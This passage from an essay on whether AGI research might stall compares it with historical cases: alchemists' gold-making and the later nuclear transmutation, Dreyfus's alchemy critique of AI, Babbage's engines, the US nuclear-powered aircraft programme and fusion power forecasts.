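Principe says there was no single cause. He notes that French industrial chemistry began to prosper in the early eighteenth century, so a skilled chemist could expect to earn more in a glass or porcelain works than from attempts at transmutation. In Germany, where mining mattered more and no central academy had comparable authority, authors kept publishing on gold-making into the 1760s. Some high-ranking Swedish chemists were still working on it in the 1750s.

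Principe has also changed his view of how suddenly the pursuit ended. In his earlier paper he called the loss of gold-making "sudden and definitive". He later found notebooks in French archives showing that nearly all the Academy's chemists between 1720 and 1770 privately either kept trying to make gold or defended the possibility. Geoffroy remained interested after 1722. Charles Dufay ran many experiments in the 1720s and 1730s, some of which, according to his manuscripts, turned silver into gold. Guillaume-François Rouelle, one of the most important chemists of the century, kept a secret laboratory in Paris and told the students in his annual course that the most learned chemists did not doubt transmutation.

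These men all kept their posts and taught and published as chemists, and chemistry flourished after publicly giving up one of its central aims. The three official bans had achieved very little because the chemists kept their salaries and laboratories and could carry on. Loss of reputation was more effective, but even then the work continued out of sight for fifty years before it faded.

### The revival of the 1850s

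Principe cannot say whether any of the Academy's chemists were still trying to make gold in the time of Antoine Lavoisier, who reformed the theory of the elements in the late eighteenth century. By the middle of the nineteenth century, leading chemists again thought that making gold might be possible. They had counted more than sixty elements, which seemed too many for all to be elementary. The atomic weights also appeared to be whole-number multiples of hydrogen's, as if every element were a condensed form of hydrogen. Jean-Baptiste Dumas, one of France's most eminent chemists, argued in 1851 that metals were compounds.

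In the early 1850s, the chemist Théodore Tiffereau told the Academy that he had made gold in Mexico. It invited him to speak and appointed three distinguished chemists, including Dumas, to investigate. Tiffereau said that he had three times turned an alloy of silver and copper into gold with nitric acid and sunlight. He could not repeat this in Paris, and suggested that French sunlight was too weak. About forty years later, after biologists had discovered microbes that process nitrogen, he proposed that microbes found in Mexico but not in France had caused the change. Lakatos would have called this a degenerating programme, because each new explanation was added to account for the same failure.

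The commission never reached a verdict. By the end of the century, the Academy regarded metals as true elements and had lost interest in transmutation. Tiffereau was still publishing pamphlets in 1906 about the gold he claimed to have made. So chemists had publicly dropped the goal more than a century before they had strong scientific reasons to do so, and they took it up again when new discoveries made it look plausible.

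### Gold from the nucleus

Twentieth-century physicists found that one element can turn into another if the nucleus of the atom changes. A gold nucleus has 79 protons, a mercury nucleus 80 and a lead nucleus 82. The alchemists were right in a loose sense that metals consist of the same ingredients in different proportions, but chemical reactions rearrange only the electrons around the nucleus and cannot change the number of protons. Jowett (2025) recounts in *Alchemy by pure light* that physicists at Harvard made gold in 1940 by bombarding mercury with fast neutrons.

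The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, near Geneva, produces gold from lead as a side effect of other research. When two lead nuclei narrowly miss each other at almost the speed of light, the electromagnetic field of one can knock protons and neutrons out of the other. The ALICE Collaboration (2024), in *Proton emission in ultraperipheral Pb–Pb collisions at √sNN=5.02 TeV*, measured how often these near misses released zero, one, two or three protons. A lead nucleus that loses three protons becomes gold. The detectors counted the escaping particles, and the physicists inferred from those counts that gold had formed.

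CERN's 2025 announcement, *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC*, reports that the collider makes up to about 89,000 gold nuclei per second at the ALICE experiment. From 2015 to 2018, it made about 86 billion across its four main experiments, with a total weight of 29 trillionths of a gram. Each nucleus breaks up within a fraction of a second, when it hits the equipment. Most are unstable forms of gold. The purified lead that CERN uses costs more by weight than gold.

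Fusion power plants may offer a more practical method. In *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons*, Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi (2025) simulated a plant whose neutrons would convert one form of mercury into ordinary, stable gold. They calculated that it would produce about two tonnes of gold a year for each gigawatt of heat, enough to double the plant's revenue. Their company, Marathon Fusion, would first need a working fusion power plant.

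Making gold was therefore possible all along, but alchemists could not have done it with furnaces and acids, even in another thousand years. They had no way of knowing that atoms had nuclei. The physicists who finally made gold relied largely on knowledge from research with other aims. After a century without AGI, researchers might likewise be missing a discovery that their existing methods could never produce.

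### Dreyfus's comparison with AI

Nine years after the Dartmouth summer study, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI to alchemy in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper he wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. He saw dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. For example, five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, but high-quality translation remained far off.

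Dreyfus compared these early results to the alchemists' success in distilling mercury from what looked like dirt, which had encouraged them to spend centuries trying to make gold. He warned that any field with an early success can use it to justify continuing indefinitely. Two AI researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had written that no evidence, argument or theorem had ever revealed an insurmountable obstacle on the way to human intelligence. Dreyfus rewrote their passage as a fifteenth-century alchemist's defence of the search for the philosophers' stone, and the argument worked just as well. The parody is fair, because the alchemists' efforts to make gold were wasted even though nobody had proved it impossible.

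Dreyfus was less fair to the alchemists when he wrote that they "refused to believe" that chemistry could not transmute metals. As Principe's work shows, nobody had yet established this. But Dreyfus did distinguish the goal from the approach. He pointed out that people eventually made gold from lead, but only after they moved from the alchemists' chemical methods to working on the nucleus. Similarly, he thought that understanding language or playing chess well would require an entirely different kind of computer, perhaps one more like the brain.

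Seymour Papert, of the AI group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He agreed that AI would deserve the ridicule if its researchers were ignoring demonstrable differences between the problems they had solved and those they hoped to solve next, but argued that Dreyfus had not demonstrated any. Dreyfus had claimed that computers could master draughts but not chess. Papert answered that no real computer could calculate every possible line of play to the end in either game. Chess has more legal moves in a typical position, about 30 against 7, but that is a difference of degree. Papert also accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one method as proof that a problem had no solution. Dreyfus had already lost a game, arranged by Papert, against a chess program written by Papert's colleague Richard Greenblatt.

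Digital computers now translate fluently and play chess far better than any human, so Dreyfus put the boundary in the wrong place. His general worry was still reasonable, since a field can have early successes, useful products and no proof against it while using methods that will never reach its goal. Alchemy was such a field, but the comparison alone could not show that AI was one too. For that, Dreyfus needed to identify an obstacle that no digital computer could overcome, as the nucleus was for chemists. Chess and translation turned out not to contain one.

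## Babbage's computer and the nuclear-powered aircraft: two programmes that were dropped

Alchemists had many patrons over the centuries, so no single patron could end the search for gold. The English mathematician Charles Babbage (1791–1871) and the engineers who tried to build an American nuclear-powered aircraft each depended on one government, and their programmes ended when that government stopped paying. Other people built general-purpose computers about a century after Babbage designed one, but nobody has flown a crewed aircraft on nuclear power.

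### The engine the government paid for

Scientists and navigators in the 1820s relied on printed tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions. Clerks calculated the numbers, printers set them by hand, and both made mistakes. The astronomer John Herschel, a friend of Babbage's, compared an error in such a table to "a sunken rock at sea yet undiscovered", according to the Whipple Museum in Cambridge.

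Babbage designed his Difference Engine to produce the tables mechanically. It used only addition, which is enough to work out successive values of any polynomial, such as x². The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 rise by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and those steps rise by 2 each time. The next step is therefore 9 + 2 = 11, and the next square is 25 + 11 = 36. Polynomials can also approximate logarithms and sines very closely, so a machine that could only add would be enough. The full engine called for nearly 25,000 parts.

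In 1822 one of Babbage's supporters asked Robert Peel, then Home Secretary, for public money to build the calculating machine. Peel was sceptical, according to the Computer History Museum's *Robert Peel (Prime Minister)*, but the Royal Society reported in favour and the Treasury agreed to pay. In *Analysis of Expenditure on Difference Engine No. 1*, Roberts found from surviving financial records that the government paid for nearly all of the machine, although many later histories say Babbage spent much of his own fortune on it. Between 1823 and 1834 the government spent £15,288 on engineering and £2,190 on buildings. Babbage worked unpaid and turned down well-paid posts.

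Work stopped in March 1833 after a quarrel between Babbage and Joseph Clement, the toolmaker who made the parts. Roberts suspects that slow payment was the main cause. Clement had to finance most of the work himself until engineers had certified his bills and the Treasury's auditors had checked them. By the time work stopped, he had finished a small working section of the engine. Swade, in *Why we should remember the public announcement of the Difference Engine*, calls it the first successful automatic calculating machine.

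### The Analytical Engine and the end of public money

By 1834 Babbage had thought of a much more ambitious machine, the Analytical Engine. The Difference Engine could do only one kind of calculation, but the new machine would carry out any sequence of arithmetical operations its user specified. It would hold numbers in a "store" and do arithmetic on them in a "mill". Punched cards, an idea Babbage took from the Jacquard silk loom, would determine which operation came next and which numbers it used. The machine could also repeat a group of instructions, or switch to a different group depending on the result of an earlier calculation. According to Swade, the designs contain almost every logical feature of a modern digital computer.

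The government never paid for any of this. Babbage employed draughtsmen and workmen at his own expense, while ministers still had to decide what to do about the unfinished Difference Engine. In 1835 the Chancellor of the Exchequer proposed another £1,500 for it, but Parliament wanted a report from the Royal Society first. Babbage thought a committee of engineers should judge the machine instead. Nobody consulted either group, and seven years passed without a decision.

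In 1842 Babbage pressed Peel, now prime minister, for a decision. Finishing the Difference Engine might cost another £16,000, and Peel's government was trying to save money. It consulted two astronomers, Herschel and George Biddell Airy, the Astronomer Royal. Airy advised the Treasury that the engines were "useless", according to the Computer History Museum's *George Biddell Airy*. Roberts describes Herschel's answer as rather non-committal, while the Computer History Museum considers it elaborately supportive. Peel ended the project. Babbage met Peel to try to change his mind, but they argued and Babbage stormed out.

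Lord Rosse, the president of the Royal Society, took up the cause of the Difference Engine in 1852. In a speech that Babbage reprinted in his memoirs, Rosse recalled asking a leading engineer whether the improvements in machinery that came from the engine had already more than repaid its cost, and the engineer answered "unquestionably". Rosse then proposed that the government find out whether anyone could finish the engine under contract, and at what price. The government was facing a political fight and did nothing.

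A few years later the government did buy a difference engine, designed by the Swedes Georg and Edvard Scheutz. History of Information's *Having Refused to Support Babbage, the British Government Pays* recounts that the medical statistician William Farr first used it in 1859, to calculate and typeset a table of life expectancy. Officials evidently wanted reliable tables, and the Scheutz machine could supply them, though it could not do what the Analytical Engine was meant to do.

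### The isolated successors

The thesis *The Little Engines That Could've* describes how Babbage went back to the Analytical Engine late in life, intending to build it. He died in 1871 without doing so. His son Henry, a retired general, published a collection of papers on the engines in 1889, assembled several small demonstration pieces from leftover parts and built a simplified version of the Analytical Engine's mill. After that, work on the general-purpose computer lapsed, except for that of two men working separately.

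Percy Ludgate (1883–1922) was an amateur inventor in Dublin who worked for a firm of accountants. In 1909 he published a design for a machine that would store 192 numbers of 20 digits each and multiply them by a method he had invented. It was the second design for a general-purpose computer, and he had begun it without knowing about the first. He died at 39, and as far as anyone knows he never built the machine.

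Leonardo Torres Quevedo (1852–1936), a Spanish engineer, had far better resources. He designed airships and cable cars, and built an automatic machine that played a simple chess endgame. Torres knew of Babbage's work, and in 1914 he explained how electrical parts could succeed where Babbage's purely mechanical ones had not. In 1920 he demonstrated a calculator that users operated from a typewriter. He did not build a full general-purpose machine, and nobody took over his plans.

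Several groups then built programmable computers within a few years of each other. Konrad Zuse, who had one running in Berlin in 1941, started without knowing about Babbage. Howard Aiken, who designed the Harvard Mark I of 1944, knew of him. McGovern, in *Charles Babbage's Difference Engine*, suggests that one of Henry Babbage's demonstration pieces, which had ended up at Harvard, may have inspired Aiken. In 1945 Alan Turing designed an "Automatic Computing Engine", named in tribute to Babbage.

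Some of the later builders had heard of Babbage, but there is little sign that they worked from his drawings. At first the Mark I could not choose between instructions based on an earlier result, a problem Babbage had solved a hundred years before. Aiken is unlikely to have left this feature out if he had studied the designs closely. Babbage's successors seem to have drawn encouragement and a name to cite from him, but had to work out most of the engineering again.

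### Why nobody carried on

Cost explains why Peel stopped funding Babbage's work, but not why no one else funded it. The government spent about £1,600 a year on the Difference Engine, and Roberts puts its total budget at £50–60 million. A richer or more patient government could easily have continued. The Analytical Engine would have cost more, and no private buyer had a reason to pay for it.

People often blame the machine tools of the time. To test this, the Science Museum in London spent five years and £750,000 building Difference Engine No. 2, a later and simpler Babbage design, for the bicentenary of his birth in 1991. Tech Monitor reported that the museum regarded the three-tonne machine as proof that Babbage had failed for political, social and financial reasons. But the builders used modern machining, so their success mainly shows that the design was sound. The section that Clement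 finished in 1832 is better evidence about precision, because he made it with the tools of his day. Neither machine shows whether his workshop could have built something as complicated as the Analytical Engine.

The lack of a paying user probably mattered more. Airy ran the Royal Observatory, which needed a great deal of calculation, but even he saw no use for Babbage's engines. A machine that can do any calculation is valuable only to someone with many different calculations to do, and before the twentieth century few people had enough to justify the price. That changed in the Second World War. A German aeronautical research institute helped fund Zuse, and American scientists used the Mark I for the project that built the atomic bomb.

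The gap lasted as long as it did, though, mainly because there was no community to continue the work. After Clement stopped work in 1833, Babbage used his own money to hire Clement's chief draughtsman, Jarvis, because he feared that the necessary skills would otherwise disappear. A programme that depends on employing one draughtsman is very fragile. Alchemists had passed their recipes and apparatus from one generation to the next, and could sell medicines and metalworking skills. Babbage had no group of students, and although his engine may have improved British machinery, other workshops benefited and none of the money came back to him.

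All this limits how much anyone could have learned from the years of failure. Davidson's model counts a year as a trial only if a serious field spends it trying. Hardly anyone tried to build a general-purpose computer in the 96 years from Babbage's conception of one to 1930, so the lack of one by then was weak evidence that it was extremely difficult to build. Zuse had one working in 1941.

### A bomber with almost unlimited range

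Unlike Babbage's computer, the nuclear-powered aircraft had large contractors, thousands of staff, and the support of two armed services and a committee of Congress. The industry had asked for the work. Fairchild decided in October 1945 to seek military sponsorship, as *Convair Nuclear Propulsion Jet* recounts, and the Air Force gave it a contract the following May.

The Air Force wanted to overcome the limited range of aircraft that burn chemical fuel. By 1955 it had issued a formal requirement for a nuclear-powered bomber that could take off from deep inside the United States, reach any target in the world by a roundabout route and fly home. A reactor would heat the air in the jet engines instead of burning fuel. Two companies worked on rival versions. In General Electric's "direct cycle", air passed through the reactor and out of the back of the engine. In Pratt & Whitney's "indirect cycle",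 liquid metal carried the heat from the reactor to the engines.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the programme after it ended. GAO's *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* puts the total cost at $1,040 million. The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of reactors, each paid about half, and the Navy contributed $14 million.

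Some of the reactor work went well. In November 1954 the Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran a small reactor at the temperatures a jet engine needs, which nobody was known to have done before. In January 1956 General Electric ran a jet engine using only heat from a reactor. By early 1961 the company had started two engines and brought them to normal operating speed on nuclear power alone. All these tests took place on the ground, where weight didn't matter.

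### Shielding, weight and crashes

A working reactor gives off radiation that would kill a nearby crew. Power stations and ships block this with thick layers of concrete, lead or water, which are too heavy for an aircraft. The designers therefore planned to divide the shield, with one part around the reactor and another around the crew. This saved weight but left the rest of the aircraft exposed, so engineers had to find out how radiation affected tyres, oils, insulation and electronics.

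The direct-cycle engine was simpler, but air carries heat poorly, so the reactor had to be large and needed a large, heavy shield. The indirect-cycle engine allowed a smaller reactor and a lighter shield, but as late as 1959 nobody had used its coolant in a reactor, and its metal alloy was still under development.

A converted B-36 bomber carried a small reactor into the air to test the shielding. The test flights began in September 1955, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The World Wasn’t Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025), and the aircraft had flown 47 times by March 1957. The reactor ran during some of these flights but never powered the aircraft.

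A crash could also scatter radioactive material, so in 1957 an official committee advised flying test aircraft over the ocean from a coastal or island base. The Atomic Energy Commission later refused to allow test flights from its site in Idaho, where it had just spent $8 million on a hangar and other buildings. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, the plan was for a shielded locomotive to tow the aircraft in. The crew would then leave through a lead-lined hatch and walk through tunnels to a changing room to take off their contaminated clothes. By October 1962 the hangar had been used only for storage.

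The planned first flight was repeatedly postponed, and it was no closer in 1960 than it had been in 1952. In 1952 the Air Force was aiming for late 1956. In 1955 General Electric expected to begin flight tests by the end of 1960. In 1957 the Air Force gave the date as late 1963 or 1964, and in 1960 the target was the middle of 1965.

### How rivalry and fear prolonged it

The government nearly ended the nuclear-powered aircraft programme in 1953. An advisory committee recommended halving it, and the National Security Council decided the country did not need it. General Electric carried on with unspent money from earlier years. By December the Air Force was again insisting an intercontinental bomber was of the "highest priority", and a year later the programme was growing. In December 1956 the government cancelled the planned supersonic bomber because its predicted weight had risen and supersonic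 range had fallen. Research on the engines continued, and by the following April the Air Force had new target dates.

The Navy wanted its own nuclear aircraft, and in 1957 it proposed fitting a reactor to the Princess, a large British flying boat. The Air Force objected that this would take General Electric's engineers away from its bomber, and told the Navy to find its own money and preferably another contractor. This competition wasted effort, and the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy complained in 1959 that it had "plagued the program from the start". The competition also helped the programme survive. In the same statement, the committee cited the two services' separate requirements as a reason to spend more. Four months later the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who spoke for all the services, admitted that they could not yet establish a military requirement for the aircraft, though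 they still wanted the work to continue.

Fear of the Soviet Union was the other main reason the programme kept going. In October 1957, days after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, a subcommittee of the Joint Committee appealed to President Eisenhower for a stronger nuclear aircraft programme. In December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that observers had seen a nuclear-powered Soviet bomber flying over Moscow. *Fakes that pay off*, published by Ingenium, Canada's national science museums, calls that bomber "totally fictitious". Hundreds of American newspapers repeated the story, and a toy company sold a plastic model of the aircraft. Time's *Slow Bird* reported that the Pentagon doubted the claim but was preparing for the propaganda that would follow if the Soviets did fly first.

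The rumours had a real Soviet effort behind them. Garthoff (2016) describes a competition between the two countries from the mid-1950s into the early 1960s. From 1961 the Soviet Union flew a converted bomber with a reactor on board, but, like the American test aircraft, it used ordinary engines.

This fear had a limited effect. Eisenhower rejected a crash programme in February 1958, only four months after Sputnik, because he thought an early demonstration flight would delay a useful aircraft. Rivals who distrust each other may find it hard to stop, as Chalmers's audience at West Point argued about AI. Here the rivalry kept about $150 million a year going into what the Joint Committee called a "holding operation", but it never led to an order to build the aircraft.

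### Missiles get there first

The Air Force had started work on ballistic missiles in about 1946, the same year as the nuclear aircraft. A missile could carry a nuclear warhead to another continent in well under an hour, with no crew to protect and no need to come back. As missiles improved, the nuclear bomber's supporters adapted their plans, and by 1958 they were proposing an aircraft that would stay in the air for long periods and launch missiles.

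In July 1959 Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, concluded that the military could not rely on a nuclear aircraft for useful missions before about 1970. He wrote that after spending most of $900 million, the programme was still at least four years from an aircraft that could "just barely fly".

President Kennedy cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft programme on 28 March 1961, two months after taking office. In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961), he explained that a militarily useful aircraft was "still very remote" after nearly fifteen years, and that the first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. General Electric publicly disputed both points, according to the LA Daily Mirror's *Kennedy Kills Project to Build Atomic Airplane* (2011). Supporters had claimed that an aircraft could fly in 1963 for less than $200 million. Kennedy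 had good reason to doubt them, given how often the date had slipped.

He did not mention missiles when explaining this decision, but we can infer fairly confidently that they played a part. Elsewhere in the message he asked for a much larger force of submarines armed with Polaris missiles and for twice the production capacity for Minuteman, a land-based missile. He also cut back the B-70, a very fast bomber that burned ordinary fuel, and he explained that it would not be ready in useful numbers until well after 1965, by which time the country would have plenty of missiles. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to a nuclear bomber that might be ready in 1970.

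Technical difficulties alone probably would not have ended the programme. It recovered from discouraging reviews in 1953 and 1956 because the Air Force still wanted a weapon that could reach any target from American soil. By 1961 the Air Force had other ways to do that. Ordinary bombers had also improved, and Kennedy asked for money to be able to keep an eighth of the heavy bombers in the air at any time. The Polaris submarine used a reactor for much the same purpose as the aircraft, to stay out of an enemy's reach for long periods, and a submarine can carry heavy shielding.

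The aircraft programme ended even though more than 7,000 people were working for its contractors. Time's *Grounded by the Budget* reported "howls of consternation" from manufacturers, and the governor of Idaho warned Kennedy that losing 500 jobs would be disastrous for the state. Some of the staff and equipment moved to a new research programme on reactors and heat-resistant materials, with a first-year budget of about $20 million. The Atomic Energy Commission argued that the earlier work had been very valuable to the space programme, but admitted that it could not put a figure on the benefit.

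### Why only one of them came back

Both programmes left behind an unfinished machine and a goal that nobody had shown to be impossible. After work stopped, changes elsewhere strengthened the case for Babbage's computer and weakened the case for the nuclear bomber. Telephone engineers developed reliable electrical switches, radio engineers developed electronic valves, and armies and scientists came to need far more calculation. These changes made a general-purpose computer cheaper to build or more useful, so people who had barely heard of Babbage had reason to try to build one. Better missiles, submarines and ordinary aircraft reduced the need for a nuclear bomber, and would have done so even if someone had solved the shielding problem.

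In 2018 Russia announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik, which has the long range that the Air Force wanted and no crew to shield. Nobody has restarted work on a crewed nuclear-powered aircraft.

A substitute can end a programme only if its funders want something they can get another way. The Air Force wanted to strike distant targets, and the aircraft was a means to that. The government wanted tables from Babbage's Difference Engine, so the Scheutz engine replaced it, but the Scheutz engine could not replace a machine that could do any calculation. AI research has far too many laboratories and sponsors to lapse after one minister's decision, as Babbage's work did. It could be more exposed to a substitute, if its funders found that narrower AI gave them most of what they had wanted from AGI.

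## Nuclear fusion: seven decades of funding without a power station

Nobody has built a fusion power station in more than seventy years of trying, and people can already get electricity from coal, gas, uranium, wind and sunlight. The work has continued despite these substitutes, unlike work on the nuclear bomber, which better missiles helped to end. Governments still pay for fusion research, and private investors put more money into it in the year to July 2026 than in any earlier year on record.

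### What the power station has to do

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the sun. The easiest reaction to use on Earth combines two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, into a helium nucleus and a fast neutron. Nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide fast enough, so the fuel has to be hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons, and no solid container can hold it.

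Magnetic confinement uses magnets to hold a very thin plasma away from the walls of the machine, which is usually a doughnut-shaped device called a tokamak. Inertial confinement usually uses lasers to crush a pellet of fuel so quickly that some of the fuel fuses before the pellet flies apart.

A power station would also have to turn the neutrons' energy into electricity and keep running for years. It would need to make its own tritium, which is scarce and radioactive, by letting neutrons strike lithium. Arianna Gleason of SLAC, an American national laboratory, said in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* that nobody has made and recycled tritium at the rate a commercial plant requires. She considered materials the biggest obstacle, because parts of the reactor must survive years of extreme heat and radiation.

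### Two measures of progress

The triple product is a plasma's density multiplied by its temperature and confinement time. Confinement time is roughly how long the plasma would take to cool if the heating stopped. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) compiles these figures for decades of experiments.

Suppose the fuel in a tokamak has a density of 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, which is far thinner than air, and a temperature of 15 kiloelectronvolts (keV), or about 170 million degrees. If the confinement time is two seconds, the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time is 10²⁰ × 15 × 2, or 3 × 10²¹. That is roughly the level at which the reaction could keep itself hot without outside heating, a condition called ignition. A laser experiment can reach ignition with a confinement time of about a ten-billionth of a second, because its fuel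 is many times denser than lead.

Density and time can make up for each other in this way, but neither can make up for a low temperature. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, give the example of MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories. Its triple product exceeded 10²¹, which would put a hot tokamak close to breakeven, but MagLIF's fuel reached only 2.6 keV, too cold to get that close.

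The other measure is the energy gain, Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy used to heat the fuel. Scientific breakeven is Q = 1. A power station needs a much higher Q because it loses energy in making electricity and in running its heaters. Suppose it turns 40% of its heat into electricity, and its heaters deliver 40% of the electricity they use to the fuel. Each unit of heating then takes 2.5 units of electricity, but at Q = 1 the plant would generate only 0.8 units in return. It would need a Q of a little over 5 just to power its own heaters, and more to supply any electricity to the grid.

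### From secret research to the oil crisis

Dean's *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research* recounts that American, British and Soviet physicists began work on controlled fusion around 1950, independently and in secret. The hydrogen bomb, which releases fusion energy all at once, worked within a few years. That success probably made a power station look closer than it was.

In January 1958 researchers at Harwell, in England, announced that a large ring-shaped machine called ZETA had probably achieved fusion. They had detected neutrons, and Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, told reporters he was 90% certain that these came from fusion in hot plasma. By May the researchers had found that instabilities had produced the neutrons by accelerating a small number of nuclei, while the rest of the fuel was much too cold for fusion. The failure was very public, but the British government kept funding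 the research. Later that year Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union published their secret fusion work, which showed that none of them could keep a plasma confined for long.

In 1968, the physicist David Rose predicted that full-scale development of fusion could begin within five years and that fusion might supply the grid 20 to 30 years after that, according to Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*. His timeline would have put fusion power on the grid between 1993 and 2003.

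Rose had some reason for optimism. In the same year, Soviet physicists reported that their T-3 tokamak had held a much hotter plasma for much longer than any Western machine. Western researchers were doubtful, so a British team took a laser to Moscow in 1969, measured the temperature themselves and confirmed the Soviet results. Princeton soon converted its main fusion machine into a tokamak. Researchers kept their goal but changed their approach because a rival's result had survived an independent check, a kind of evidence alchemists never had.

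At about this time, the world was spending around $120 million a year on fusion, half of it in the Soviet Union and a quarter in the United States, according to an article reprinted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). The 1973 oil crisis then gave the American government a pressing reason to want new energy sources. The pseudonymous blogger Dumb Ape (2026) writes in *Fusion-Pilled for the Wrong Reasons* that the American fusion budget rose tenfold, from $30 million to $300 million a year by 1977. Between 1976 and 1979, construction began on four large tokamaks: TFTR at Princeton, JET in England, JT-60 in Japan and T-15 in the Soviet Union.

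### Arrival dates that depended on budgets

In its *Fusion Power Program Plan* (1976), the Energy Research and Development Administration, then in charge of American fusion research, estimated that a demonstration reactor would cost about another $15 billion, in 1978 prices. The reactor could be running between 1993 and 2005, depending on progress and on budgets over the next few years. The version of the plan described in most detail had a target of 1998. The agency also considered a low level of funding at which researchers would keep learning about plasma but might never build a practical reactor.

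In 1980 Congress passed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act by a large majority, setting a national goal of having a demonstration plant at about the turn of the century. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2005) calls this a "$20 billion, 20 year" effort. President Carter signed the act and lost the election a month later. Oil became cheap again, and the Reagan administration thought public money should fund basic research while industry paid for demonstration plants. According to Dean, the government never implemented the act. It cut fusion budgets heavily in the 1980s and 1990s and built no major machine to follow the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor.

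By 1990 the United States had spent about $11 billion on fusion, in 1990 prices. The 1976 estimates implied a total of about $36 billion by the time a demonstration reactor was running. The official target date had moved to 2020, and later moved to 2025. In 1995 a panel of presidential advisers accepted that funding for a reactor by 2025 was unlikely, and focused mainly on designing a cheaper research programme.

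In a talk, Dean (2004) summed up the 1990s as a budget cut and a "restructuring towards science". This was goal displacement. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, a history by the Congressional Research Service for members of Congress, raises the question of whether American fusion research was a science programme or an energy programme. The difference affects how long the work can last, because an energy programme has failed if there is no power station by the promised date, while a science programme can succeed every year by learning something about plasma.

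Fusion researchers often answer jokes about their predictions by pointing to these budgets. Carlos Romero Talamás, who founded the company Terra Fusion, told Gizmodo that government funding was never adequate and followed politics more than scientific progress. When money was short, many of his colleagues moved to other subjects, and many did not return when funding recovered, so the field lost practical experience as well as time.

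The reply is fair for the 1976 plan. Its forecast depended on funding that never came, so the absence of a reactor in 1998 is little evidence of poor judgement. In Davidson's terms, years of thin funding should count as less than full trials. But nobody knows whether the full budget would have been enough. Fusion projects that did get their money have also run late. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, missed its 2012 deadline for ignition by ten years. A lack of money can also be used to excuse almost any failure, much as alchemists could always blame the recipe. Romero Talamás and others who make the argument also stand to gain from larger budgets.

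### Is fusion always thirty years away?

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the old joke against 45 statements published between 1985 and 2022. They fitted a curve to the statements about a first plant supplying electricity, and read off how far away it seemed at different times:

| Year, approximately | Years until first plant | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
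| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 |

Takeda and his colleagues concluded that the joke was wrong, since the expected wait had changed and was now getting shorter. The expected dates, calculated by adding the wait to the year of each estimate, give a more mixed picture. Between 1993 and 2013 the expected date slipped by about 28 years, more than the 20 years it would have slipped if fusion had stayed thirty years away, but it did not slip over the following ten years.

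The data can't support much more than that. A straight line through the statements shows no statistically significant trend for either a first plant or commercial power, although the curves fit better. About a dozen of the 45 statements only repeat a version of the joke. Takeda and colleagues counted one author's remark that fusion "has been 50 years away since I was a boy" as a forecast of 50 years. Several of the recent forecasts describe the plans of private companies, which need to sound confident to raise money, and Takeda co-founded a fusion company himself.

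In Physics Today, a veteran of sixty years in the field gave a different version of the joke, in which the reactor was ten years away when the programmes were ten years old, twenty years away when they were twenty, and so on. This is almost exactly what Laplace's rule implies. With one-year trials, someone who has seen n years of failure should expect to wait another n + 1 years for an even chance of success. Honest forecasters who knew only how long people had been failing would therefore predict longer and longer waits. Fusion researchers knew much more than that, so their forecasts should have been better.

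The same veteran recalled that people used to tell the thirty-year joke about electric rocket engines. Hundreds of spacecraft now use them.

### What the machines have achieved

Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 survey covers the main results so far. The last two rows of this table are design targets.

| Machine | Date | Fusion output | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| JET | 1997 | 16 megawatts at peak | 0.67 |
| JET | 2021 | 59 megajoules | 0.33 |
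| JET | 2023 | 69 megajoules | 0.37 |
| NIF | December 2022 | 3.15 megajoules | 1.5 |
| NIF | April 2025 | about 8.6 megajoules | 4.13 |
| SPARC | under construction | 50–100 megawatts | over 10 |
| ITER | under construction | 500 megawatts | 10 |

The triple product of tokamaks rose by a factor of several thousand in the roughly thirty years between T-3 and the mid-1990s. Wurzel and Hsu found that the tokamak records TFTR set for triple product in 1996 and JET set for Q in 1997 still stood in August 2025. JET released more energy per experiment in its last years, but this was because researchers were practising long pulses for its successor. Its final energy record was 69 megajoules, or about 19 kilowatt-hours, which is roughly two days' electricity for a European household.

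Branahl would probably call this a stagnant programme. Tokamak researchers knew their next step required a bigger machine or stronger magnets, but for a long time they had neither.

NIF was the first facility to pass breakeven. On 5 December 2022, its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target, and fusion released 3.15. Researchers there had passed breakeven ten times by May 2026, and Tammy Ma of Livermore told Gizmodo that no other facility had come close to NIF's gain. NIF is still very far from being a power station. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver 2.05, so fusion released about 1% of the energy the facility used. The lasers also fire one to three times a day, according to Gleason, and a power station would need about ten shots a second.

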